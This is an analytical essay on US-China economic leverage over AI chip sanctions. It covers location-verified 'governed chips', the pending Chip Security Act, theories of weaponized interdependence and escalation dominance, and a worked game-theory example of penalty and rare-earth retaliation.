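# Weaponized interdependence and escalation dominance in AI chip sanctions

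## Governed AI chips, chokepoints and the problem of retaliation

A state that exports AI chips on conditions must decide what to do when a buyer breaks them. The obvious penalty is to stop the supply, which would probably be enough against most buyers. China is harder to punish because it can retaliate. In *How to Fight an Economic War*, the sanctions specialist Edward Fishman (2026) estimates that China refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths, which go into the strong permanent magnets that makers of cars, wind turbines and missiles need. If Washington cut off Chinese firms for disabling the controls on American chips, Beijing could stop the flow of magnets to American factories.

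The enforcing state is the country that threatens or imposes the penalty, and the target state is the country whose firms or agencies it suspects. The target state's counter-leverage is its ability to harm the enforcing state in return. If both governments believe that losing magnets would hurt the enforcing state more, or sooner, than losing chips would hurt the target, then the target can break the conditions and expect little worse than a protest. Whether the penalty deters violations therefore depends largely on whether the enforcing state has escalation dominance, the ability to raise a conflict to a level where the opponent does worse and cannot improve its position by escalating further. The United States and China went through parts of this sequence of penalty and retaliation in 2025, but over tariffs and export controls rather than broken conditions on chips.

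### AI chips and governed chips

An AI chip is a processor that carries out very large numbers of simple arithmetic operations at once. Training a large language model is mostly multiplying big tables of numbers, and answering a user's question takes a smaller amount of the same work. An ordinary processor, which carries out only a few instructions at a time, would take far too long. Most AI chips descend from graphics processors, so the industry still calls them GPUs (graphics processing units). Developers link thousands of them in a single data centre.

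Nvidia, a Californian company, has more than 85 percent of the market, according to Fishman. It designs its chips but leaves most of the manufacturing to TSMC in Taiwan, which in turn depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. The United States therefore shares control over AI chips with a small group of allied countries that it leads.

A governed chip is an AI chip with technical controls on where, by whom or how the buyer may use it. Ordinary export control applies mostly before shipment. Once the government has granted an export licence and the seller has shipped the goods, they rely on the buyer's promises and occasional visits. A governed chip's controls still apply after shipment. A location check, for instance, gives the seller or a regulator evidence of where the chip is. A usage licence goes further by letting the chip work only while it holds a valid permission.

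Tampering means disabling, altering or deceiving such controls. It differs from diversion, which means moving chips to a place or an owner that the export licence does not allow. A smuggler can divert a chip without touching anything inside it, and the cases now before Congress concern diversion. On 1 December 2026 two House committees questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, for 11 hours about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. In his prepared statement, Huang said that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that by the end of the day the senior Democrat on one of the committees was saying that Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had gone to China. This is one participant's account of a closed session, but it helps explain why the idea of building checks into the chips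 has gained ground so fast.

### Which controls exist

Location verification already exists in a limited form. An Nvidia press release of 30 November 2026 describes Fleet Intelligence, a 2025 tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small share of the millions installed. Nvidia now says it will require the tool for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. It also says it will continue visiting customers' sites after shipment to check that the chips are where they should be. Bloomberg considers this a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American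 technology’*.

Nvidia adopted these rules itself and could relax them just as freely. A neocloud that refused to run Fleet Intelligence would come into conflict with Nvidia, its supplier, but the refusal alone would not violate a federal requirement. As of 5 December 2026, no US statute requires exported AI chips to carry a location check.

The Chip Security Act might change that. Its sponsors introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. According to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), that version would require the Secretary of Commerce, within a year of enactment, to mandate a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that leaves the country or moves within or between foreign countries. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether anyone has illegally diverted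 the chip. The requirement applies "to the maximum extent practicable" and covers only techniques that are feasible on the day the law takes effect.

The bill defines the mechanism broadly, covering software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and expressly includes periodic on-site audits. Rehman, who disclaims any legal training, reads the bill as letting Commerce choose any one of about four options. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists three: inspections of facilities, attestations by companies, and location signals or "pings", with which a GPU would report its whereabouts when it comes online. If Commerce chose pings, the bill would put governed chips on the market by law, whereas audits would leave the chips unchanged and only add inspections.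 Rehman rightly objects that the bill calls for periodic inspections rather than surprise ones, since a firm that knows when the inspector is coming can move what it does not want seen.

Whether pings would work is disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked, according to Newsroom America. Foster has an interest in the answer, but Nvidia's decision two weeks later to make its own location tool compulsory for a whole class of customers makes it hard to argue that location reporting itself is infeasible. It is still unclear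 how well any such system would withstand a customer who wants to deceive it, which is a harder task than helping honest customers prove their honesty.

The Chip Security Act has good prospects. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, which Cooper and Burke (2026) compare in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).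 Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, adds that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, and that the text could appear within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The Chip Security Act is not yet law, but it is reasonable to plan for 2027 on the assumption that some version of it will be.

Its two companions are the Match Act, which deals with chipmaking equipment, and the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, which the US government still allows into China case by case.

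Usage licences are further off and, for now, only one congressman's plan. Newsroom America reports that Foster intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that licence before the chip could connect.

### The legal means of chip sanctions

Chip sanctions are penalties that cut a firm or country off from AI chips, from the tools and software for making them, or from rented computing on them. The United States already has most of the legal powers it would need to impose them, and it created those powers for other purposes long before anyone proposed governed chips.

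The basic instrument is the export licence. Under the Export Administration Regulations, BIS decides which goods need a licence for which destinations, and whether to grant it. It can also tell a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence to ship to a particular customer. The Entity List names firms and institutions to which suppliers may not ship listed goods without a licence. The foreign direct product rules reach furthest, because they extend American licensing to goods that foreign firms make in foreign factories with certain American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip plant uses these, so Washington can forbid a Taiwanese manufacturer to supply a Chinese customer, as it did in 2020 with the telecoms company Huawei.

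Rented computing is the newest addition to the export controls. A Chinese firm that cannot buy a chip can rent time on one in, say, Malaysia, without the chip entering China. The US Commerce Department has issued remote access rules to address this. NVIDIA says that it is applying the rules worldwide and supports legislation to authorise them, which suggests that their current legal basis is not entirely secure.

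The US government does not always use the instruments it has. In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own block list. Yet by Nvidia's account, the government never placed Megaspeed on the Entity List or sent an "is informed" letter about it. Gioino reports that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has blamed the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, for not blacklisting the firm sooner. Enforcement can stall within a single US department, so the delay can be explained without a Chinese threat over magnets.

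### How a hub becomes a weapon

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Farrell and Newman, gives the standard explanation of why one government can cut off a foreign factory's access to a foreign supplier. The article starts with Donald Trump's decision in May 2018 to reimpose sanctions on Iran. Many of the penalties applied to foreign firms that might have no presence in the United States. Those firms had to take the penalties seriously because so much of the world's finance runs through American institutions. Weaponized interdependence is the use of such central positions in economic networks to spy on other states or coerce them.

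The argument begins with the shape of networks, which consist of nodes (a bank, an internet exchange, a manufacturer) and the ties between them. The number of ties a node has is its degree. In many real networks, a few nodes have a very high degree and the rest have a very low one. The textbook explanation is preferential attachment. In this model, each newcomer to a network picks one partner, and picks node *i* with probability *k*ᵢ / Σ*k*ⱼ, where *k* is a node's degree and the sum runs over all nodes. A node with 90 ties is therefore nine times as likely to be picked as a node with 10, and each new tie makes it more likely to be picked again.

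Farrell and Newman need only a slight tendency for newcomers to connect to well-connected nodes, because this produces sharp inequality over time. They say the exact statistical distribution does not matter to their case. They also describe other forces with the same effect. Some services become more valuable to each user as more people use them. Large suppliers often have lower costs. Firms at the centre of a network see more of its activity and learn faster, so others want to connect to them.

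Network hubs can form without government planning. Banks joined SWIFT, the cooperative that carries payment messages between them, because other banks were already there. Such a hub is very hard to dislodge because a challenger must offer a better service and also persuade a great many users to switch at roughly the same time. Farrell and Newman expect hubs to become entrenched over the short to medium term, though they allow that networks may change in the long run.

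Hubs are mostly in the advanced industrial economies, and disproportionately in the United States, which led the relevant industries when the latest wave of globalisation began. A state with jurisdiction over a hub can give it orders if the state also has the necessary laws and agencies. It can make the hub hand over what it knows about the traffic passing through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one observer could watch everybody. It can also make the hub refuse service to an adversary, or to third parties who deal with the adversary, which they call the chokepoint effect.

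Farrell and Newman test their argument on two networks, financial messaging and the internet, and the results show why the proviso about laws and agencies matters. In finance, the United States and its allies could both monitor other states and cut them off, so long as the allies agreed with one another. On the internet, the United States could monitor others on its own because it could require its own firms to supply information, but it had no domestic institutions that would let it demand that other states be removed from the network. The United States was central to both networks, so centrality alone cannot explain the difference.

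AI chips fit this account fairly well. Nvidia and TSMC are both hubs. The United States has direct jurisdiction over Nvidia and claims authority over TSMC through its foreign direct product rules, and it has an agency, BIS, to give the orders. Governed chips would strengthen both the panopticon and chokepoint effects. A location check applies the panopticon effect to individual processors, with records passing from the customer's data centre to a federal auditor. An operating licence of the kind Foster has in mind would extend the chokepoint effect past the point of sale, because the issuer could decline to renew the licence on a chip the customer has already paid for.

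Rare earths fit the theory of weaponized interdependence less neatly. Farrell and Newman distinguish their idea from the older one of bilateral dependence, in which one state relies on another for a good and has no alternative supplier. They also say that commodities with a fair number of suppliers and no need for shared infrastructure probably fall outside their theory. Rare earths have few suppliers, so that exclusion doesn't apply, but China's hold over them owes more to concentrated refining capacity than to network effects like those that draw new banks to SWIFT. The article offers only anecdotal evidence on physical supply chains. The classification makes no practical difference to a motor factory that has run out of magnets, but it matters to anyone estimating how long the shortage will last, because building refineries elsewhere takes money and time, while displacing a network hub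 also requires the cooperation of its users.

### Dependence that runs both ways

Farrell and Newman's theory was an argument against Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose *Power and Interdependence* shaped the study of interdependence from the 1970s on. Keohane and Nye accepted that the United States looked like a hub as a first approximation, but thought it a mistake to picture the world as an American hub with dependent spokes. They expected several hubs, and expected the asymmetries to shrink as other countries filled the gaps in the network. They thought dependence would tend to be reciprocal, and a state trying to exploit it would hurt itself. Nye later argued similarly that states with entangled systems have less reason to launch cyberattacks on one another. Farrell and Newman replied that the important networks had converged on hubs and spokes, and that nothing in how such networks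 grow would even them out.

The reply has held up for single networks. By Fishman's count, the dollar is still involved in nearly 90 percent of foreign exchange transactions, and Nvidia's market share hardly suggests that power in AI chips is evening out. But the multiple hubs that Keohane and Nye described have also emerged. China came to dominate a different network instead of filling the gap in AI chips, so Washington and Beijing now depend on each other, though the dependence within each network is one-sided.

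*The Weaponized World Economy*, a 2025 Foreign Affairs cover essay by the pair who coined "weaponized interdependence", revises their earlier account to include retaliation. It recalls that for over two decades the United States unilaterally used chokepoints in finance, information and technology against others. It treats the "framework deal" that Washington announced with China in June 2025 as the start of a different age, in which Americans learn what it is like to be the target. The essay compares the spread of economic weapons to the spread of nuclear ones. The comparison is useful because a state with a monopoly on such weapons can get by with a doctrine for attack, while a state with an armed rival must also think about defence, retaliation and where to stop. The comparison is weaker on durability. Unlike a nuclear weapon, an economic weapon loses force as soon as its victims find another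 supplier, and Fishman points out that each use gives them a fresh reason to look for one.

For many years China lacked the institutions that, under the theory, a state needs to exploit a chokepoint. It already dominated rare-earth refining in 2010, when shipments to Japan dried up during a dispute over a fishing boat, but Chinese officials denied imposing an embargo. From 2020 Beijing built a system of controls that it could use openly. The Ministry of Commerce set up an Unreliable Entity List in September 2020. An Export Control Law followed in December, which provides for licences on sensitive goods and claims some jurisdiction over conduct outside China. The system clearly borrows from American practice. Unlike a blanket embargo, licensing also lets a government supply a carmaker while refusing an arms maker, or approve just enough shipments to keep negotiations going.

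### Three tests of a chokepoint

Fishman, who directs the centre for geoeconomics at the Council on Foreign Relations, warns against seeing chokepoints everywhere and sets three tests for identifying one. A single country or a coalition of close allies must hold a dominant share of the market. Buyers must have no substitute in the short term. And the holder must be able to do the target serious harm while suffering little itself.

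Fishman has in mind a share near 90 percent. American tariffs show what happens when the share is much lower. The United States is the world's largest importer, but it takes only about 13 percent of global imports, so a country that lost the American market altogether could still sell to the rest of the world. In 2025 tariffs sharply cut Brazil's and China's sales to the United States, yet both countries set annual records for total exports.

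Medical masks show how quickly a chokepoint can disappear. In January 2020 the United States bought roughly three-quarters of its masks from China, while domestic producers met less than a tenth of demand. When the pandemic began, Beijing held back exports to supply its own people, and American stores ran out. Health authorities discouraged the public from wearing masks so that doctors and nurses could have them. That February, masks would have been near the top of any list of Chinese chokepoints. By the summer they were plentiful enough for states and cities to make them compulsory, and within a year of the outbreak American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. Production could grow this fast because masks are simple and take little capital to make. Rare earths take longer to replace. A mine typically needs nine years to reach production, and even Bessent optimistically allows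 two years for breaking China's hold on the supply chain.

Fishman is right that masks fail the second test. But the test doesn't specify how long "short term" is, and whether a good is a chokepoint depends partly on how quickly the dispute has to end. The mask shortage lasted several months and changed what governments told their citizens to do. If Beijing had demanded a concession in March 2020, knowing that American factories would catch up by July might not have reassured American officials much.

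Fishman uses Canada to illustrate how self-harm limits American leverage. Canada sends more than 75 percent of its exports to the United States and cannot redirect its pipelines, but a 25 percent tariff on Canadian goods would cost each American household about $700, by one economist's estimate. Washington soon exempted most of those goods, and by December 2025 the effective rate on Canada was 3.1 percent. Rare earths are the opposite case. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024, whereas losing even part of the supply of one such metal could cost the American economy hundreds of billions of dollars, according to a US Geological Survey estimate.

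That comparison counts only lost sales as harm to China. It leaves out possible US retaliation, which is the main difficulty in a dispute over chips. Even without retaliation, estimates of how much a country would hurt itself by using a chokepoint can be wrong. Before the 2026 war, analysts assumed that Iran would not close the Strait of Hormuz because doing so would require mines, and Iran's own oil had to pass through. Instead, Iran attacked a few ships with cheap drones and missiles, which kept other countries' tankers away while its own kept sailing.

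AI chips easily pass the first of the three tests, as long as the allies keep cooperating. Whether they pass the other two is more debatable, since Chinese companies make their own AI chips and Nvidia would lose significant revenue if sales were cut off.

Fishman distinguishes measures that weaken an adversary from measures that coerce one, and observes that they call for opposite policies. To weaken China, the United States should withhold its best chips now, whereas to deter China from some future act, it should let Chinese firms come to depend on American chips and keep the cut-off in reserve. A penalty for tampering is a deterrent, so it fits the second policy. The AI Overwatch Act fits the first, and Congress is about to put it in the same defence bill as the Chip Security Act. There may be good reasons to want both, but a buyer who has already lost access to the best chips risks less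 by tampering with the ones that remain.

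## What escalation dominance means and when it decides a dispute

Strategists developed the idea of escalation dominance for nuclear war. It grew out of the escalation ladder, which the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described in *On Escalation* (1965). The ladder is the ordered set of steps, or rungs, by which a dispute can become more damaging. Kahn's version had 44 rungs in seven groups, running from manoeuvres short of a crisis to all-out attacks on civilians. More than half involved some use of nuclear weapons, according to RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study for the US Air Force.

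In passages that the Hudson Institute has collected, Kahn calls the ladder a convenient list of a strategist's options in a two-sided confrontation. He did not mean it as a forecast, and he says that many paths lead from a small crisis to all-out war, none of them inevitable.

### Why one strong rung is not enough

Kahn also introduced the term "escalation dominance", according to *The False Allure of Escalation Dominance* (Fitzsimmons, 2017). One side has it when it is so superior over a range of rungs that its rival always sees further escalation as a losing bet. RAND defines it as a situation in which the rival has no useful escalation left, and adds that dominance makes threats powerful only to the extent that the rival knows about it.

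The range matters because a state that is losing on one rung can move to another. The Soviet army was much stronger than NATO's forces in Cold War Europe, but that advantage would have decided a war only if it stayed conventional, and NATO could threaten to use nuclear weapons. Western strategists then worried that the Soviet Union might do well in a limited nuclear war too. NATO would then have had to choose between losing and escalating further, which might have done more harm than anything it was fighting for could justify.

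Governments have often misjudged how an opponent could respond to escalation. Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War to break a stalemate, expecting no response that would cancel the advantage. Britain fought on, and the United States entered the war sooner than Berlin had expected. Even a badly outmatched state can usually still escalate in some way. In 1991, while losing to an air campaign, Iraq fired missiles at Israel, hoping to change the course of the war, but Israel stayed out and the attempt failed. RAND concludes that true escalation dominance is rarely attainable against a serious opponent and is better treated as an aspiration than as a policy objective.

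RAND also finds two faults in the ladder metaphor. The first is that real measures don't fit a single order of severity. It is hard to say whether using poison gas on a battlefield ranks above or below dropping conventional bombs on a city, and just as hard to rank a ban on chip sales to one company against a halt in exports of one metal. The second is that people climb ladders deliberately, whereas governments sometimes escalate by accident and find it harder to come back. RAND instead compares escalation to crossing a treacherous mountainside, with the most extreme violence at the bottom.

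### Shared risk and resolve

The economist Thomas Schelling thought that strength on each rung might matter much less than Kahn's term implies. If two states can destroy each other, any fight between them carries some risk of running out of control, which threatens both. Escalation then becomes what Schelling called a competition in risk-taking, and the state willing to run more risk can win it even if it would lose the battle. According to *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution 30 Years Later*, Schelling therefore thought that the purpose of using a nuclear weapon in a regional war would be to raise the enemy's risk, and that military efficiency should not govern the choice of weapons and targets.

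How much risk a state will run depends on its resolve, meaning how much harm it will accept rather than back down. Stronger states do not necessarily have more resolve. In Schelling's example, a squad and a division are equally potent, as far as the important threats are concerned, if a clash between them could start an unintended war. The political scientist Robert Jervis quotes this passage to challenge Schelling's own concession elsewhere that military superiority gives some help in a contest of nerve. In *The Madness beyond MAD*, Jervis (1984) objects that Schelling gave no argument for that concession, and thinks it false once both sides have plenty of nuclear weapons. (MAD is mutual assured destruction, in which either side can destroy the other even after suffering an attack.) Jervis was criticizing the American strategy of the day, which aimed to meet and block Soviet forces at any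 level of conflict.

Kahn also recognized this. He too used the phrase "competition in risk-taking", and The New York Review of Books compared his account of escalation to the adolescent game of chicken. In *The Concept of Escalation*, Kahn (1970) argued that a step up the ladder would often involve only a small sacrifice relative to the victory it could bring if the other side did nothing. Governments are deterred by the fear that the other side will react, or overreact. In a later book, he observed that early British nuclear forces could probably have hurt the Soviet Union more than Soviet forces could have hurt the United States. Yet he was reasonably sure that Soviet leaders did not worry much about the British, while American leaders worried a great deal about the Soviet Union. Kahn explained that deterrence depends heavily on what each side believes about the other's determination.

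That later book, published in 1984 after his death, also contains a demanding version of escalation dominance, in which Soviet leaders must always prefer conciliation to continued conflict and escalation. RAND's definition is mostly about damage and options, while Kahn's 1984 version is about what the opponent would choose, so it already includes how much the opponent cares. An economist can estimate damage before a crisis but cannot tell from that alone who will yield. If dominance means that the opponent would rather yield, the dominant side wins by definition, but nobody can be sure which side is dominant until the crisis comes.

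Looser definitions have the same problem. Omar AlUbaydli, in Derasat's *Why escalation dominance is not formal game theory but is still useful*, counts a better ability to tolerate retaliation as one form of dominance, which lets him say that the United States lost in Vietnam because it lacked escalation dominance, despite its overwhelming military power. RAND is rightly wary of that kind of explanation. NATO came close to escalation dominance over Serbia in the 1999 air campaign, but RAND points out that the term adds nothing to what an observer must already know to apply it. Serbia hoped that various things, from air defences to help from abroad, would weaken NATO's resolve, and one after another they failed to do so.

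Some advocates of nuclear superiority assume that capacity produces resolve. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) describes them as seeking the capacity, "and hence the resolve", to win at every level of escalation. Schelling and Jervis would dispute that resolve follows from capacity.

### A ladder with three rungs

This invented example keeps damage fixed and changes only resolve. State A sells governed chips, and firms in State B have been tampering with them. A wants its controls respected, and B wants to be free of them. A can stop chip sales to a few of B's firms. B can respond by stopping its magnet exports, and A can then stop all chip sales and rented computing. The units are arbitrary.

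| Highest step taken | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|
| A penalises a few firms | 1 | 2 |
| B retaliates with magnets | 6 | 3 |
| A escalates to a full cut-off | 10 | 12 |

Each row gives the total losses if the contest settles there and both states live with the measures in force. Either state can instead give way. The measures then end, and that state loses its stake, which is what the disputed matter is worth to it. A's stake is 5, so if A ignores the tampering, it gives way at the outset and loses 5.

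Game theorists solve such a problem from the last move back, because each choice depends on what would follow it. Suppose B's stake is 8. After a full cut-off, B would lose 12 by holding out and 8 by giving way, so it would give way. A can foresee this, so it would answer retaliation with the full cut-off and get what it wants. B can foresee that it would lose 8 by retaliating but only 2 by putting up with the original penalty, so it does not retaliate. A therefore imposes the penalty, since it loses 1 by doing so and 5 by doing nothing.

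Now suppose that B's stake is 15. B would rather lose 12 from a full cut-off than 15 from giving in, so it would hold out. A would therefore lose 10 by escalating, 6 by living with the retaliation and 5 by giving way, so it gives way once B retaliates. B therefore retaliates against any penalty. A loses 5 whether it ignores the tampering or penalises it and then backs down, so even a slight extra loss from a failed attempt, such as a few weeks without magnets, deters A from ever penalising it.

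The table is the same in both cases. A can take the last step, B suffers more from it, and B has no higher step to take. An analyst who looked only at damage would conclude that A has escalation dominance in both cases. By Kahn's 1984 test, A has it only in the first case and loses it once B's stake rises above 12.

It is realistic to assume that B might care more than A. Fitzsimmons points out that in the most likely crises with China or Russia, the opponent's core interests would be at risk, while America's stake would be more abstract, such as stability or its credibility. The same could be true of tampering. One batch of altered chips matters to the enforcing state mainly as a precedent, while the target state may regard those chips as essential to its AI industry.

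But A can penalise B without being able to win on the top rung. Suppose B's stake is still 15, but A has stockpiled enough magnets to reduce its loss from retaliation from 6 to 4. A would now rather live with the retaliation than give up its stake of 5. Retaliating would raise B's loss from 2 to 3 and gain it nothing, so B doesn't retaliate, and A can penalise. Raising A's stake from 5 to 7 instead would have the same effect. The stockpile makes A able to endure retaliation on the middle rung, and the higher stake makes it willing to, though neither gives it a stronger weapon.

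Real governments also have to guess each other's stakes. If A can't tell whether B's stake is 8 or 15, then after retaliation it must choose between giving way, which loses it 5 for certain, and escalating, which loses it nothing if B backs down and 10 if B doesn't. Escalation is worthwhile only if A thinks B is more likely than not to back down. Even if B would back down, it has good reason to act as if it wouldn't. A therefore learns very little from a public vow to fight on, since B would make it either way.

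### What changes when the weapons are economic

A government can lift an export ban a month after imposing it, but it can't take back a nuclear strike. This makes the first steps of economic escalation more tempting, and it also lets a target hope that the punishment won't last. In 2018 Washington cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American inputs, including Qualcomm's chips, and within weeks ZTE announced that its main operations had ceased. Fishman recounts that ZTE survived because Xi Jinping personally asked Donald Trump for a reprieve and got one.

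Schelling's mechanism is also weaker in a trade dispute. A competition in risk-taking needs a disaster that neither side would choose but both might stumble into. A trade dispute can set off a market panic, but governments usually have time to notice the damage and stop, so the contest is more about waiting than brinkmanship. Stopping still takes both governments, since, as Kahn observed, one side can start a quarrel alone but it usually takes two to reach an agreement.

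The table also simplifies by giving each loss a single number, when losses change over time. Buyers who lose a supplier can often live off their stocks for a while. The damage rises when the stocks run out and falls again as replacements arrive, so the side that is ahead in the second month may be behind in the twentieth. Fishman advises against tightening sanctions little by little, because the target starts finding workarounds as soon as the first measure appears and the pressure tends to level off. One of Russia's most prestigious universities, for example, now offers a master's degree in sanctions evasion. He also warns that a symbolic measure in a crisis can reveal reluctance to enter a wider fight. Escalating gradually lets a government learn how its opponent reacts, but it also gives the opponent time to learn.

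Governments rely on private firms to carry out most of a trade conflict. In EconoFact's *How to Win a Trade War* (2026), an interview with the economist Chad Bown and the journalist Soumaya Keynes, Keynes calls companies "extremely reluctant soldiers". A government may want to move a supply chain away from a rival, but the companies that have to move it answer to shareholders. This limits Beijing too. Bown says engineers who take Chinese smartphones apart find that Huawei, which US rules bar from Western chips, basically uses Chinese ones. Its competitors Oppo and Vivo still rely mainly on Western technology, although their government has pleaded with them to buy Chinese.

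An economic war also involves the public from the first week, as importers run short and shoppers notice higher prices. Kahn thought nuclear war was especially volatile because leaders could fight one without first mobilising their citizens, so ordinary reluctance would not restrain them. In an economic war that restraint is present from the start, and political tolerance for pain therefore affects the result much earlier than in Kahn's scenarios.

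Economic weapons also lose force with use, because other countries prepare for them. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States restricted Russian firms' access to parts of its financial system, and China concluded that it might be next. In 2015 China launched its own payments network, CIPS, which now has about 1,700 participating institutions in more than 120 countries. Fishman sees CIPS as insurance rather than a replacement for the dollar, since it is large enough to keep a meaningful amount of trade going if the United States cut China off. A's loss of 10 from a full cut-off should therefore include the loss of some future leverage.

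Using a chokepoint doesn't always erode it. A chokepoint lasts longer when the obvious alternatives belong to allies who join in using it. In the three years after the G7 froze Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, the dollar's share of international payments rose at the expense of the euro, the pound and the yen, whose governments had joined the freeze.

### Bessent, Posen and Fishman

In spring 2025, as the Trump administration raised tariffs on Chinese goods above 145 percent, Scott Bessent said that China had made a big mistake by retaliating because it was "playing with a pair of twos". *The High Cost of "Easy Wins" in the US-China Trade War*, published in The Geopolitics, quotes his reason, which was that the United States exports to China only a fifth of what it imports from China. By this reasoning, the country with the trade deficit has the advantage because it can tax more of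 the other's goods.

The fraction is doubtful. The United States exported $199.2 billion of goods and services to China in 2024 and imported $462.5 billion, so the true ratio was over two-fifths. But the argument would fail even if the fraction were right. It shows at most that China would run out of American goods to tax before the United States ran out of Chinese ones. That is an advantage only in tariffs, and China could retaliate in other ways. Keynes thinks Beijing learned from the tariff exchanges of Trump's first term that it needed something stronger, and built the bureaucracy to restrict its exports.

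Adam Posen, who heads the Peterson Institute for International Economics, published the opposing view in April 2025 in an essay titled "Trade Wars Are Easy to Lose". "It is China that has escalation dominance in this trade war," he wrote, as Foreign Affairs quotes him. In Fishman's summary, Posen holds that Beijing can answer any American economic weapon with a stronger one because China controls critical goods. Posen advised pursuing détente until the United States depended less on those goods. China Daily's *Trade wars to cost US dearly, warns Peterson Institute researcher* (2025) reported the argument two days after the essay appeared. Since dominance works only if both sides recognise it, the publicity may have helped Beijing slightly.

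In the Geopolitics article, the political scientist Bahram Kalviri makes a very similar case in more detail. When trade stops, the surplus country loses money and the deficit country loses goods. A government can replace lost money by borrowing or drawing on savings. It can also spread the burden across the country and help its exporters find other customers. But a missing ingredient for a medicine can't be replaced in the short run, and the shortage hits particular factories and households hard. Kalviri adds that the United States depends on foreign capital, so a reckless trade policy could also raise its borrowing costs.

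This argument is a clear improvement on Bessent's because it considers how easily each side can replace what it loses, rather than the trade balance. China's record total exports in 2025 also support the claim that it could find other customers. But the trade surplus explains little of China's leverage, which comes from the few goods that Americans cannot replace. Most of what they buy from China has substitutes, though these cost more. By the same reasoning, the United States has leverage wherever it sells something that China cannot replace, regardless of the trade balance.

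Fishman replies that America's chokepoints in the dollar, advanced semiconductor technology and jet engines are far harder to overcome than China's. Refining rare earths is capital-intensive and polluting, but other countries could learn to do it. In his view, Washington has lacked the political will to absorb economic pain. He notes that the White House retreated from tariffs whenever markets fell and, during the 2026 war with Iran, lifted sanctions on about 140 million barrels of Iranian oil to lower prices.

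Fishman relies too heavily on the ZTE case as a precedent for an escalation that forces Beijing to back down. The case shows that an American cut-off can cripple a large Chinese company. But it is poor evidence about who would prevail if China hit back, because ZTE was only one company, Trump relented, and in 2018 Beijing had not yet built the licensing system it now uses to control mineral exports.

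"Harder to overcome" also refers to how long a weapon stays effective, which is different from how quickly it does damage. If a dispute ends within three months, the side whose cut-off stops factories in week six may win, even if the other side's cut-off would have done more damage over five years.

Posen and Fishman can both explain an American retreat. In the three-rung example, A might back down because every further step would hurt it more than B, which is roughly Posen's view. It might also back down because it can't bear the harm at the middle rung, even though the top rung would hurt B more, which is roughly Fishman's view. The two retreats would look the same from outside. On Posen's account, Washington would suffer more and still lose if it became tougher, while Fishman thinks it could make Beijing yield. Posen would therefore reduce dependence first, and Fishman would prepare credible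 threats and persuade voters to accept the harm.

### Mutually assured disruption

Perhaps neither side dominates, and each deters the other. The political scientist Thomas Christensen calls this "mutually assured disruption", after the nuclear term "mutually assured destruction". Each country can seriously harm the other's economy whatever the other does first, so neither has much to gain from escalating to the highest level.

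In a post that Econlib quoted in May 2025, Kyle Chan, who writes about Chinese industry, similarly argued that neither side had escalation dominance because both had already gone far beyond trade measures. That reason is too weak, since a state could have many kinds of measures available and still lose on all of them. Mutual deterrence requires each side to have at least one measure the other can't bear. Keynes comes closer to this when she says that a country can't hope to find all its own vulnerabilities and so needs some strength it can use to hit back at a bully.

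Chan argues more convincingly that both governments believed they had escalation dominance, and that this made matters worse. Bessent said China was playing with "a pair of twos", while China's Ministry of Commerce promised to "fight to the end". Fitzsimmons had warned in 2017 that a side which thinks itself dominant tends to underestimate its opponent's resolve. When both sides think they are dominant, they can escalate a long way before either finds out it was wrong.

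Economic deterrence is sturdier than nuclear deterrence in one respect. A nuclear power has to worry that a surprise attack will destroy its weapons before it can use them, but a ban on chip sales doesn't damage China's magnet factories. China can therefore still retaliate whatever Washington does to its chip supply, and Washington can still retaliate if China cuts off its magnets. Economic deterrence is more fragile in other respects. Countries survive disruption, so a government with a high enough stake may decide to put up with it. Both sides are also looking for new suppliers. If one expects to escape its dependence first, it has a reason to wait, and the other has a reason to act before it loses its leverage.

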